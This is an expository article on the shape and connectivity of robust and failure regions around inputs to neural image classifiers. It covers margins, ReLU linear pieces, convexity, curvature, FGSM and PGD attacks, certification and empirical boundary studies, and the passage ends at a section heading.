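# The shape and connectivity of robust regions in neural network input space

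## Classifiers, perturbation sets and failure sets

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. Neural networks label ordinary images accurately, but a change that no person would notice can make them return a wrong label. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) reports that shifting each pixel value in a photograph by about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record changed the label given by GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network. Researchers call an input altered in this way an adversarial example.

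Much of the research on adversarial examples concerns how small a change can break a prediction. The changes under consideration divide into a harmless set and a harmful set, and either set may bend, consist of separate pieces or surround part of the other. Two classifiers can have their nearest failure at the same distance and still differ greatly in where their other failures lie.

### Scores, margins and the size of a change

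An input x is a list of d numbers, such as one per pixel of a greyscale image. The network computes a score f_s(x) for each label s and predicts the label with the highest score. Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein (2018), in *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions*, define a label's decision region as the set of inputs where its score is strictly higher than every other label's score. An input where two labels tie for the highest score therefore belongs to no decision region.

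Now fix one input x with correct label y, and add to it a change δ, which is also a list of d numbers. The margin is the lead of the correct label over its strongest rival:

g(δ) = f_y(x + δ) − (the highest f_s(x + δ) among all labels s other than y)

If the correct label scores 4.1 and the runner-up 3.6, the margin is 0.5. A positive margin means a correct prediction. A tie, where the margin is zero, counts as a failure. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for programs that try to prove networks robust, uses the same convention.

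We can measure the size of δ in several ways. Its ℓ∞ size is the largest amount by which any coordinate changes, its ℓ2 size is its ordinary straight-line length, and its ℓ0 size is the number of coordinates that change. For example, the change (0.3, −0.4) has ℓ∞ size 0.4, ℓ2 size 0.5 and ℓ0 size 2. (ℓ0 is not strictly a norm, because doubling a change leaves its ℓ0 size the same.) In the plane, the changes of ℓ∞ size at most 1 fill a square, those of ℓ2 size at most 1 fill a disc, and those of ℓ0 size at most 1 make up the two coordinate axes.

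The perturbation set B is the set of changes δ that a researcher chooses to consider. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) choose all changes up to a fixed ℓ∞ size ε as a rough stand-in for "looks the same to a person", and remark that better notions of visual similarity deserve study. For images, x + δ must usually also have legal pixel values.

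B then splits into the robust region, where g(δ) > 0, and the failure set, where g(δ) ≤ 0. The robust region is the part of the correct label's decision region reachable from x by changes in B, shifted so that x sits at δ = 0. Beise, Dias Da Cruz and Schröder (2018), in *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks*, call the part of a decision region that lies in a set K the decision region "in K".

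People often quote a prediction's robust radius, the distance from x to the nearest failure in a stated norm. Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2018), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, write it as the problem of finding the smallest δ for which some other label's score reaches or passes that of the originally predicted label. The radius depends only on the nearest failure, so it does not determine the rest of the failure set.

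### A failure in the shape of a diamond

The running example has only two input coordinates, so that a reader can draw it. Its perturbation set B is the square [−1,1]², every change that moves each coordinate by at most 1, and its margin is

g(δ) = |δ₁ − 0.5| + |δ₂| − 0.2

With no change to the input, g(0) = 0.5 + 0 − 0.2 = 0.3, so the prediction is correct. The prediction fails when |δ₁ − 0.5| + |δ₂| is at most 0.2, which describes a filled diamond centred at (0.5, 0), with corners at (0.3, 0), (0.7, 0), (0.5, 0.2) and (0.5, −0.2). The margin is lowest at the centre, where it equals −0.2. The diamond has area 0.08 in a square of area 4, or 2 per cent of B, and the rest of the square is robust. The failure nearest to the unchanged input is the left corner (0.3, 0), so the robust radius is 0.3 in both the ℓ∞ and the ℓ2 norm.

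A very small neural network computes this margin exactly. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is the function ReLU(t) = max(0, t), which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones by zero. Since |t| = ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t),

g(δ) = ReLU(δ₁ − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − δ₁) + ReLU(δ₂) + ReLU(−δ₂) − 0.2

This network has one hidden layer of four neurons. We can treat it as a two-label classifier by setting the correct label's score to the sum of the four neurons' outputs and the wrong label's score to the constant 0.2.

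### Why a ReLU network is linear in pieces

Each neuron in the example is either on and passes its number along, or off and outputs zero. As long as no neuron switches, the network only multiplies by constants and adds, so its output is an affine function of the input, meaning a linear function plus a constant. The literature loosely calls such functions *linear*.

The argument carries over to any network with one hidden layer. *ReLU Networks as Random Functions* (2025) writes the output of such a network as W₂ ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, where the W are matrices of weights and the b are lists of constants. The activation pattern is a list with a one for each neuron that is on and a zero for each that is off. If Z is the matrix with this list on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the output is W₂Z(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, which is affine in x while Z is fixed. The inputs that share a pattern satisfy one linear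 inequality per neuron, so they form a polytope, which is a polygon in the plane and a flat-sided solid in three dimensions. Grigsby and Lindsey (2020), in *On transversality of bent hyperplane arrangements and the topological expressiveness*, use "polytope" only for bounded sets, while Croce and colleagues also use it for unbounded pieces. The two usages agree inside a bounded B, since every piece there is bounded.

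In the running example, the neurons switch along the lines δ₁ = 0.5 and δ₂ = 0, which cut the square into four rectangles. In the upper left rectangle, g(δ) = 0.3 − δ₁ + δ₂. There, g(δ) ≤ 0 in the triangle with corners (0.3, 0), (0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.2), and predictions are correct in the remaining pentagon. Each of the other rectangles also splits into a triangle and a pentagon, and the four triangles together form the diamond.

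In deeper networks, a second-layer neuron receives its input from the first layer, whose slopes change from piece to piece, so the surface on which the neuron switches is flat within each piece and bends at the walls between pieces. Gaines and Bi (2026) give a two-dimensional example in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*. Three first-layer neurons cut the plane into seven regions along three straight lines, and a second-layer neuron adds a bent line that cuts six of the seven in two, for a total of thirteen. Such a bent surface can cross itself or come in separate parts, but every resulting region is still a polytope. Croce and colleagues give the inequalities that define these polytopes, one for each hidden neuron, and show that one forward pass of x is enough to compute both the inequalities and the affine function that holds around x.

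Within one polytope all scores are affine, so the correct label outscores each wrong label on one side of a hyperplane. The part where it outscores all of them is therefore also a polytope, without the faces where there is a tie. The part where a given wrong label ties or beats the correct one is a polytope too, so the failures within one linear region form at most one polytope per wrong label, and these may overlap. If B is a box, the parts inside B are still polytopes because the intersection of two polytopes is a polytope, as Croce and Hein (2018) point out in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*. The network has finitely many activation patterns, so the robust region and the failure set are both finite unions of polytope pieces. If B is an ℓ2 ball, the pieces next to its surface have a round side but are still convex.

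A ReLU network divides its input space into finitely many polytopes, but the number can be very large. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) shows a small network that divides the square [−1,1]² into 91 polytopes, and the number grows exponentially with the size of the network. Checking every polytope would in principle find the nearest failure, but Croce and Hein conclude that this is infeasible for a network of ordinary size. However, Gaines and Bi prove that, for almost every choice of weights, a polytope has on average at most 2d neighbours, where d is the number of input coordinates, regardless of the network's depth or width.

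### Words for shape

Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023) observe in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* that decision regions are unions of convex sets, and so may be non-convex or disconnected.

A set is *convex* if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex Optimization*, write the segment between x₁ and x₂ as the points θx₁ + (1 − θ)x₂ with θ between 0 and 1. A brick is convex, but a crescent is not, because the segment between its tips passes outside it. The overlap of two convex sets is always convex, but their union often is not. For example, two bricks laid end to end at a right angle form a shape with an inner corner, which is not convex.

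A set is *star-shaped* if it has at least one centre from which the straight line to any point of the set stays inside the set. This is a weaker condition than convexity. A convex set is star-shaped about every one of its points, while a plus sign is star-shaped about its middle but not convex. For changes to an input, the natural centre is δ = 0. If the robust region is star-shaped about 0 and a change leaves the prediction the same, then so does every weaker version of that change, such as one half or a tenth as strong.

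A *connected* set is all in one piece. Nguyen and colleagues define a set as connected if any two of its points can be joined by a continuous curve that stays within the set. Beise and colleagues use the more general textbook definition, that no two disjoint open sets can divide the set between them, and treat the path version as a stricter property. The two definitions agree for finite unions of polytope pieces. A set can be connected even if its shape is irregular, like an island with a ragged coast. An archipelago is disconnected, and each of its islands is a *connected component*, a connected part that no larger connected part contains.

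A connected set is *simply connected* if every closed loop in it can shrink to a point without leaving the set. A flat disc is simply connected, but a flat ring is not, because a loop that goes round the hole can't shrink to a point within the ring. A simply connected set can still have some kinds of hole. For example, a solid ball with a bubble inside is simply connected, because any loop in the ball can slide past the bubble and then shrink to a point.

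An *enclosed* failure is a connected component of the failure set that does not touch the outer surface of B. It is like a lake on an island, whereas a failure that reaches the outer surface is like a bay. The diamond in the running example is enclosed. Whether a failure is enclosed depends on the choice of B as well as on the network. If the perturbation set were the smaller square [−0.5, 0.5]², only the left half of the diamond would remain, and it would not be enclosed because it would touch the square's right-hand side.

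### The decision boundary and the edge of B

Writers on robustness use "boundary" for two unrelated surfaces. The decision boundary is the surface in input space where the predicted label changes, and its position depends on the network's weights. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2017) describes it, for a pair of neighbouring labels, as the set of inputs at which the two scores are equal, a surface with one dimension fewer than the input space. The edge of the perturbation set is the outer surface of B, where changes have the largest permitted size, and its position depends on the analyst's choice of ε. Crossing this edge makes a change larger than the analyst allows but does not in itself alter the prediction. In the running example, the decision boundary is the outline of the diamond and the edge of B is the outline of the square.

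At a wall between polytopes, a neuron switches and the slope of the margin can change, but the prediction usually stays the same. The lines δ₁ = 0.5 and δ₂ = 0, for example, cross the whole square, and for most of their length the predictions are correct. Croce and colleagues therefore treat the distance from an input to the nearest wall separately from its distance to the decision boundary, and they illustrate a case in which the wall is much closer.

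### Searching for a failure and proving that there is none

An attack is a search for a change that makes the prediction wrong. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), due to Goodfellow and colleagues, takes a single step. It uses the loss L, which is high when the prediction is bad and which training lowers. Backpropagation, which computes slopes in a network, shows whether raising each input coordinate would raise or lower the loss. FGSM then moves every coordinate by the full permitted amount in the direction that raises the loss: δ = ε · sign(∇L). For a linear classifier, no other change of that ℓ∞ size does more damage. Goodfellow and colleagues tested the method on a logistic regression model, which is linear, trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. With ε = 0.25, FGSM raised the error rate from 1.6 to 99 per cent. For a deep network the step is an approximation, since it uses the slope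 at the starting point for the whole distance. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the original and altered inputs typically lie in different linear regions, and that the FGSM direction crosses more regions than a random direction does. In the running example, the step can miss the diamond entirely. At δ = 0 the margin falls towards the right, so FGSM with ε = 1 jumps over the diamond to (1, 0), where the margin is 0.3 again.

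Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps. In Mądry and colleagues' version, the search starts at a random point of B, moves each coordinate a small distance α in the direction that raises the loss, and projects the result back onto B. For an ℓ∞ set, this means resetting any coordinate beyond ±ε to the nearer limit. The search then recomputes the gradient and repeats these steps until the loss stops rising, after which it restarts from another random point. In the running example, with α = 0.1 and a start at δ = 0, four steps lead to (0.4, 0), inside the diamond, where the margin is −0.1. This case is easy because the margin has a single valley and every descent leads into it, whereas the loss of a trained image classifier has many separate peaks within B. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of several images and found that the peaks it reached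 had very similar heights, but they note that this does not rule out isolated peaks that are much higher.

Failing to find a failure does not prove that there is none. A single change δ in B with g(δ) ≤ 0 proves that the network is not robust on B, and anyone can check it by running the network once. Proving robustness means showing that g(δ) > 0 for every δ in B. Since B contains infinitely many changes, no list of tested points can establish this by itself, because the margin may dip below zero between them. A certificate has to cover whole regions at once, for instance by bounding the margin from below over all of B. Zhou and colleagues train networks to misclassify a chosen change inside B while resisting attacks elsewhere, and keep the cases in which strong attacks still miss the planted failure. In such a case, a search that reports finding no failure is accurate, but a program that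 reports a proof of robustness has a bug.

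## Convexity, curvature and the shape of the robust region around an input

A list of correct predictions can prove a network robust only if we also know something about the shape of the robust region. The most useful property would be convexity. A convex set contains every weighted average of its points, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1, and every point of a box is such an average of the box's corners. So if the robust region is convex and the network predicts correctly at every corner of a box, it predicts correctly everywhere in the box. Running the network on the finitely many corners would then be enough to certify the whole box.

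That number is usually far too large. A box in d dimensions has 2^d corners, which is 4 for a square and 1,024 for ten coordinates. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs with ten labels, have 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each. That makes 3,072 coordinates, so the number of corners has 925 digits. With ten labels, a linear classifier needs only nine runs, because its margin over each wrong label is lowest at a corner that the signs of the weights identify.

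From its last hidden layer onward, an ordinary deep classifier behaves like a linear one. Tětková and colleagues recall a proof that its decision regions are convex in the space of that layer's outputs. The scores are affine functions of those outputs, so the classifier predicts a given label wherever a finite set of linear inequalities holds. Softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, preserves their order and so leaves the regions unchanged. In the running example, the last hidden layer has four neurons, and the prediction is correct where their outputs sum to more than 0.2, which is a convex set. But the map from inputs to neuron outputs is nonlinear, and the inputs that land in this convex set form a square with a diamond missing.

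That robust region is not convex. The changes (0.5, 1) and (0.5, −1) both leave the prediction correct, but their midpoint is the centre of the diamond, where the prediction is wrong. The margin is 1.3 at the two right-hand corners of B and 2.3 at the two left-hand corners, so checking only the four corners would find no error.

### Checking the edge instead of the corners

A weaker condition than convexity would still help. If the robust region is star-shaped about δ = 0, scaling down a harmless change always gives another harmless change. Every change in the box B is either on its edge or a scaled-down version of one on the edge, so if the prediction is correct on the whole edge, it is correct throughout B.

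The saving is modest, because a certificate for the edge of the box B must still cover all 2d of its faces, each of which has infinitely many points and only one dimension fewer than B.

The running example is not star-shaped about 0 either. Along the changes (t, 0), the margin is |t − 0.5| − 0.2. It falls from 0.3 at t = 0 to zero at t = 0.3, stays at or below zero until t = 0.7, and returns to 0.3 at t = 1. The lowest margin on the edge of B is also 0.3, the same as at the unchanged input, so someone who checked the entire edge would find every prediction correct and miss the diamond.

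Requiring a simple shape can also exclude much of the safe region. Although 98 per cent of B is safe, a square centred on the unchanged input stays free of failures only until its half-width reaches 0.3, when its area is 0.36, or 9 per cent of B. The part of B to the left of the line δ₁ = 0.3 covers 65 per cent, and no convex safe set covers more. The largest safe set that is star-shaped about 0 covers 91.5 per cent of B. It contains every point that can be joined to 0 by a straight line segment without meeting the diamond, and leaves out the 6.5 per cent of B that is safe but lies behind the diamond.

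For a centred box, the lost volume grows quickly with dimension. If B has ten coordinates and the nearest failure is again at an ℓ∞ distance of 0.3, the largest safe centred box fills 0.3¹⁰ of B, about six parts in a million, however small the failure set is. Certified regions that are not balls or boxes can recover some of the lost volume.

The relevant percentage depends on the source of the changes. An attacker needs only the nearest failure. In *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, Scher and Trügler (2022) consider noise and measurement errors instead. They argue that the distance to the nearest label change is not a valid measure of robustness to these errors, and they estimate the probability that an error changes the prediction. If errors in the running example were spread evenly over B, that probability would be 2 per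 cent. Their method relies on random sampling and suits only inputs with few coordinates.

### What the sign of curvature means

Whether a region is convex near a point of its boundary depends on how the boundary bends there. For a point z on the decision boundary and a direction v tangent to it, the plane that contains v and the perpendicular to the boundary at z cuts the boundary in a curve. The curvature at z in direction v is 1 divided by the radius of the circle that best fits this curve at z, so a flat boundary has curvature zero. In d-dimensional input space, the boundary has d − 1 *principal curvatures* at z, measured along mutually perpendicular directions. These curvatures include the largest and the smallest at z.

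Fawzi and colleagues give a formula for the curvature in terms of second derivatives. For a margin g with gradient ∇g and matrix of second derivatives H, and with a sign that treats the correct side as the inside, it reads

κ(v) = −vᵀHv / (‖v‖² ‖∇g‖)

If the robust region is a disc of radius r, this gives a curvature of 1/r. Positive curvature means that the boundary curves around the robust region, and negative curvature means that the failure set bulges into it. Two points on either side of a bulge can both be correct while the line between them passes through failures, so one negative principal curvature at a boundary point in the interior of B shows that the robust region is not convex. The region can still be star-shaped, because the failures may extend from the bulge all the way back to the edge of B.

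Every enclosed failure with a smooth outline has a point where all the principal curvatures are negative. The smallest sphere that encloses the failure touches it at such a point, because there the failure bulges outwards in every direction at least as sharply as the sphere. The diamond in the running example has flat sides and bends only at its four corners, always in the negative sense. The boundary in any ReLU network also bends only at the folds between linear pieces, where second derivatives do not exist. To measure curvature, researchers therefore either compare gradients a small step apart or train a network with a smoother function in place of ReLU.

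Positive curvature brings failures within reach in more directions. Suppose that the nearest failure lies at distance 1. A change at right angles to the direction of that failure never crosses a flat boundary, however large it is. If the boundary bends round the input in an arc of radius 5, the same change crosses it at distance √(2 × 5 × 1 − 1²) = 3. (The arc's radius cannot be less than 1, because the boundary would then come closer than its own nearest point.)

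*Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) uses this effect to explain why one fixed change can alter the labels of most images. The paper sets the distance to the nearest failure at 1 for every image and assumes that the boundaries near most images share m directions with curvature of at least κ. It proves that some change of length about 1/(κ√m) + 1/√κ then alters most labels, and that sampling at random from the shared directions is likely to produce one.

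### Measurements from 2015 to 2018

In 2017, Fawzi and colleagues measured the principal curvatures of the decision boundaries of two small networks, LeNet and NiN, at the boundary points nearest to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Most of the curvatures were close to zero. The boundaries bent noticeably in only a few directions, and the negative curvatures were stronger than the positive ones. They then collected the most curved directions at 100 training images, kept 200 that these images shared, and found that the boundary near other images was also curved in those directions. LeNet was much more sensitive to noise in the subspace spanned by these directions than to noise orthogonal to it. The component of LeNet's adversarial perturbations within this subspace had 0.64 of the perturbation's full length, compared with 0.25 for random noise, which is close to the √(200/3,072) ≈ 0.26 expected by chance.

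The tendency towards negative curvature suggests that robust regions are not convex. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2018) tested this over much larger distances in *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks*, the conference version of the same work. They used random weights to mix photographs to which a network gives the same label. Mixtures of two photographs kept the label about 80 per cent of the time, while mixtures of five or more usually lost it. Every mixture would keep the label if the decision regions were convex, so the regions are not convex as a whole, although paths close to straight lines appear to join images with the same label. A small B around one photograph could still contain a convex piece of such a region.

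Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, tested how stable the regions around adversarial images are under random noise. They made 125 adversarial images for each of three classifiers, two for handwritten digits and one (OverFeat) for photographs. They then added random noise to each image 100 times at every noise level and recorded the labels. The noise had to be considerably stronger than the distortion that had made the images adversarial before they left the adversarial region completely. This counts against some researchers' suspicion that adversarial images were isolated points that only a guided search could reach. The regions around the unaltered images were even more stable.

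The result is evidence against isolated points, but it is more informative about the width of the adversarial regions than about their depth. Random noise in d dimensions has only about 1/√d of its length along any one direction. OverFeat's inputs have 146,523 coordinates, so noise as long as the original distortion typically moves an image towards or away from the boundary by less than 0.3 per cent of that length. Adversarial images could therefore remain misclassified under such noise even if they lay in a broad, thin layer.

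### Fifty directions around each image

The most detailed measurements so far are in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, November 2026). They cover 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten for each label, that the study's networks classified correctly. The study used two copies each of ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70-16, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training images.

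For each image, an optimiser looks for the shortest change that alters the label. It then looks for the shortest such change at right angles to all those already found, and repeats this step until it has 50. Every altered image must have valid pixel values. The search is greedy, so it never revises an earlier direction to improve a later one. It is also approximate, so the nearest boundary may be closer than any it finds.

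The accuracies that Paiton and colleagues report for the two ResNet-50 networks show how slowly the distances grow. Divided by the accuracy on unaltered images, they give the number of images, out of 100, for which the boundary lies within a given ℓ2 distance along the first or the tenth direction:

| ℓ2 distance | Ordinary training, 1st direction | Ordinary training, 10th direction | Adversarial training, 1st direction | Adversarial training, 10th direction |
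|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

A change of length 0.25, spread evenly over 3,072 values, moves each value by about 0.0045 on a scale from 0 to 1, or little more than one step of an 8-bit image file. For most of the images, a change of this length reaches the boundary of the network with ordinary training in ten mutually perpendicular directions. A person starts to notice the changes only after the fiftieth direction for this network, and at about the twentieth for the one with adversarial training.

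A single flat boundary could not produce these numbers, because changes at right angles to the shortest path from the input to the boundary would never reach it. Either the boundary curves around the input, or other parts of it lie close by, possibly with other wrong labels behind them. Paiton and colleagues found several wrong labels around a typical image. For eight of the ten correct labels, adversarial training of the ResNet-50 networks spread the nearby failures more evenly over the wrong labels.

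The 50 directions are only the axes of a subspace, and the boundary might be further away between them. To test this, Paiton and colleagues drew 100 random directions from the subspace spanned by the first n directions, for increasing n. They located the boundary along each random direction by bisection, which finds one crossing and can miss others. The average distance to the boundary rose smoothly but less than proportionally with n, and most of the rise came in the first few dimensions. In most cases the boundary was also close between the axes, although in some cross-sections it was much further away there. The distances varied less after adversarial training.

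These averages probably make the boundary look closer than it is. Paiton and colleagues excluded every direction in which the boundary lay beyond the legal pixel range, leaving as few as 40 per cent of directions for ordinary training and 60 per cent for adversarial training. Larger changes are more likely to leave the pixel range, so the excluded directions are likely to be those with distant boundaries. The problem was worse for MNIST, whose images of handwritten digits have pixel values mostly near the ends of the range. In six-dimensional subspaces, about 90 per cent of the directions were out of range for the network with ordinary training, and the optimiser found fewer than 30 directions for more than 95 per cent of the digits.

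The sample is also small. Fifty directions are under 2 per cent of the 3,072 available, and 100 images from one collection may not represent others. Within those limits, the results varied little between the two designs or across five random seeds on MNIST. The kind of training affected them far more than the network's design or accuracy.

### Curvature of both signs

Paiton and colleagues measured the boundary's curvature for 50 of the images, in ten directions each, using ResNet-50 networks with the smooth function ELU in place of ReLU. At every boundary point they examined, some principal curvatures were positive and others negative. The boundary is therefore saddle-shaped there, and neither the correct side nor the wrong side is convex. A smooth enclosed failure must have at least one boundary point where all the curvatures are negative, and none of the examined points was of this kind.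 Enclosed failures could still exist, because the search went only to the nearest boundary in each direction and covered few points.

The average curvature tended to be negative for the network with ordinary training, as Fawzi and colleagues saw nine years earlier on much smaller networks. Curvatures were more extreme in the subspaces the search found than in random ones. After adversarial training, the boundary was much flatter, most clearly in the directions where failures are close to the input. A smaller test on WideResNet-70-16, with ten images and eight directions per image, gave largely the same results.

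This flattening confirms an older finding more directly. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) reported that adversarial training greatly reduces the curvature of the loss as a function of the input. They also trained networks with a penalty on that curvature and no adversarial examples, and these networks were about as robust as adversarially trained ones. This suggests that flatness contributes to robustness and is not just a side effect of it. However, a flatter loss does not guarantee a flatter decision boundary, because the two are different surfaces.

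Paiton and colleagues also dispute the formulas behind earlier curvature measurements. They tested several on spheres, where every principal curvature equals 1 divided by the radius. A formula from Moosavi-Dezfooli's 2019 thesis, which omits a normalising step, was off by an average of about 150,000 for a ten-dimensional sphere whose curvatures are all 0.1. The case against a similar formula, published by Poole and colleagues in 2016, is weaker. The formula's average error in each test is exactly the true curvature divided by the number of dimensions, which is the error it would have if every curvature it gave were correct except for one extra zero. Fawzi and colleagues give the version without the normalising step, so the sizes of the curvatures they report are uncertain, but the new measurements support their main observation about the curvatures' sign.

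### Older claims about where adversarial examples lie

Szegedy and colleagues suggested in 2014 that adversarial examples might lie in rare, isolated pockets. Yu and colleagues proposed in 2019 that sharp protrusions of the boundary cause them. Paiton and colleagues conclude that their own measurements contradict both ideas. They instead support the view of Goodfellow and colleagues, and of Tabacof and Valle, that adversarial examples fill large regions. The evidence is strong for the adversarial examples that a search finds first, since the boundary is close in dozens of perpendicular directions and usually between them too. It does not show that every adversarial example belongs to a large region, because an isolated pocket further out would have little effect on distances to the nearest boundary.

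Earlier counts of perpendicular adversarial directions supported the same conclusion. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) reports more than 50 such directions for 30 per cent of the test images on Inception v3, a network for photographs. On one adversarially trained version of that network, the search found no adversarial direction aligned with the gradient for about 80 per cent of the images, but at least 90 for most of the others. The paper attributes the first group to gradient masking, in which gradients no longer point towards adversarial examples that still exist. Finding no directions for an image therefore does not show that the network is robust around it.

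Other counts are less reliable. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes how to build perpendicular changes that each raise the loss by a set amount, to a first approximation. Paiton and colleagues point out that the method then clips pixel values to the legal range, which alters the angles between the changes. When they repeated the construction on 100 MNIST images, no pair was still exactly perpendicular, so the number of changes no longer gives the dimension of the space they span. Their own search avoids this by keeping the changes perpendicular and within the legal pixel range at the same time.

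*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (March 2026) infers that adversarial regions are large by measuring the regions of the other labels. It estimates the dimension of the set of inputs to which a network confidently gives a particular label. On CIFAR-10 this dimension is about 3,060 out of 3,072, whereas the images that people would place in a category such as cats span only about 20 dimensions. A set that extends in nearly every direction passes close to almost any input. If it were a flat subspace through the origin, the distance from a random input to it would typically be √(12/3,072), or about 6 per cent, of the input's length.

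## Connected and disconnected class regions

A set that passes close to almost every input could be one connected piece or many separate ones. Researchers have tried to find out which by looking for paths that connect inputs with the same label and along which the label never changes.

Robustness depends only on the part of a label's decision region that lies inside the perturbation set B. This part can be disconnected even when the whole region is connected, because every path through the region between two harmless changes may leave B. The part inside B can also be connected when the whole region is not, for example when the region consists of two distant pieces and B is small enough to fit inside one of them.

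### One piece in the plane, two in a square

Beise and colleagues construct a small network that shows the difference. It has two inputs and two hidden ReLU neurons. On the square [−1,1]², its weights give the output

F(x) = (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2 − 2 ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − 1) − 1/4

The network predicts the negative label where F is negative and the positive label where F is positive. Along the left side of the square, F is −1/4 at the bottom corner (−1, −1), rises to 1/4 at (−1, 0), and falls to −5/4 at the top corner (−1, 1). The network therefore predicts the negative label in two separate triangles, one in each left corner, and the positive label in a band between them.

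To the left of the square, the band narrows to a point at (−1.25, −0.25) and ends. A path can go around that point from one triangle to the other while F stays negative, for example along two straight lines that meet at (−1.5, 0). The negative region is therefore connected in the plane but has two pieces in the square.

Now let the square be the perturbation set B of an input at its centre, where F is 3/4. The two triangles are then the failure set. They are separate within B, although both belong to the same region of the wrong label. Neither is enclosed, since both touch the edge of B.

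Training can also produce disconnected regions. Nguyen and colleagues generated points in a square so that one label's examples fell into separate groups. A trained network with three hidden neurons assigned that label to separate parts of the square. Theorems link the ability to form disconnected regions to a network's width.

### Building a path between two images

In two dimensions, we can colour a fine grid by label and count the connected pieces. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026) point out in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume* that a grid with 100 points along each axis has 10,000 points in the plane but 100ⁿ in n dimensions. For a CIFAR-10 image, that number has more than 6,000 digits. They also argue that persistent homology, a standard method for detecting pieces and holes in a cloud of sampled points, is generally uninformative in high dimensions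 because the distances between points become almost equal. Researchers therefore test connectivity one pair of images at a time.

Fawzi and colleagues introduced the basic method in 2017. Their algorithm takes two inputs with the same label and first checks the straight line between them. If the label changes along the line, the algorithm takes the midpoint. If the midpoint has another label, the algorithm moves it by the smallest change that restores the original one. The path is now two straight segments that meet at this point. The algorithm tests sample points on both segments and, if any has another label, repeats the procedure on each half.

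They applied the algorithm to CaffeNet, a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with 1,000 labels. They tested 1,000 pairs of each of three kinds:

- two photographs with the same predicted label
- a photograph and an adversarial image, which shows something else but has the same predicted label
- a photograph and an image of random noise, altered so that the network gives it the same label.

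The algorithm found a path for every pair, and the paths were close to straight.

As far as the sampled points show, none of the 1,000 adversarial images in these pairs lay in an enclosed failure. Suppose that a small change to a photograph of a cat makes the network predict "dog", and that the network predicts "dog" all along a path from the altered image to a photograph of a dog. The dog photograph lies far outside B, so the path must cross the edge of B. Every point on the path before the crossing is a failure, so the failure that contains the altered image reaches the edge and is not enclosed.

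This evidence has two weaknesses. The algorithm checks only sample points, so a path could cross a thin strip of another label between them. More seriously, the adversarial images came from an attack, and attacks are more likely to find large failure regions than small pockets.

### Do 89 per cent of straight lines make a star?

Straight lines are a stricter test of connectivity than bent paths. In *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019) trained a 12-layer network to tell ships from planes in CIFAR-10 images. Its inputs were 200 wavelet coefficients per image, which summarise patterns of light and dark, and it labelled 84 per cent of the test images correctly. They drew a straight line between every pair of correctly labelled ships in the test set and checked points along it, spaced according to a bound on how fast the network's output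 can change.

Of these lines, 89 per cent stayed in the "ship" region. The ship with the fewest such connections had 220, and a chain of one or more such lines joined every pair of ships. The 80 per cent that Fawzi and colleagues reported for mixtures of two photographs is a less strict measure, because it is the chance that a single random point on the line keeps the label.

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary conclude that the ship region is star-shaped without identifying a centre, and their data do not support this conclusion. Even if the straight lines from one ship image to all the others stayed inside the region, that image would be a centre only for the images tested, since the region contains infinitely many other inputs.

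In the diamond example, the line between two random points in the robust region misses the diamond about 87 per cent of the time, and a few lines laid end to end can join any two points. Yet the region is not star-shaped, because whichever centre we choose, the diamond blocks the straight lines to the points directly behind it. A region can therefore have nearly the same share of unbroken lines as the ships, at 89 per cent, and still surround a failure.

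Results for other networks are also mixed. *Neural Expansion* (2026) follows straight paths from training images to test images of the handwritten digit 6. Some paths keep the same label throughout, while others pass through several labels.

Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, make a narrower claim about stars. Their algorithm starts from one photograph, say of a goose, and moves towards another, say of a terrier. It removes the part of each step along the gradient of the loss, so that the network's confidence in "goose" barely changes, then adds a small correction that raises that confidence. The final image looks like the terrier, but the network still labels it "goose". Images on the straight line between it and the original photograph usually keep that label too. For a normally trained ResNet-50, the average confidence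 in the original label along such lines was 0.96.

Any set of lines from a single point forms a star, so the lines from the photograph to many such images are less informative than the areas between them. Balasubramanian and colleagues sampled triangles with the photograph at one corner and two of the final images at the others. In the ordinary network, the average confidence in these triangles was only 0.56, and about half of the points had a confidence within 0.1 of the photograph's, so the star has large gaps between its lines. For a ResNet-50 with adversarial training, the average confidence was 0.83, and 79 per cent of the points were within 0.1.

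### Paths that keep the network confident

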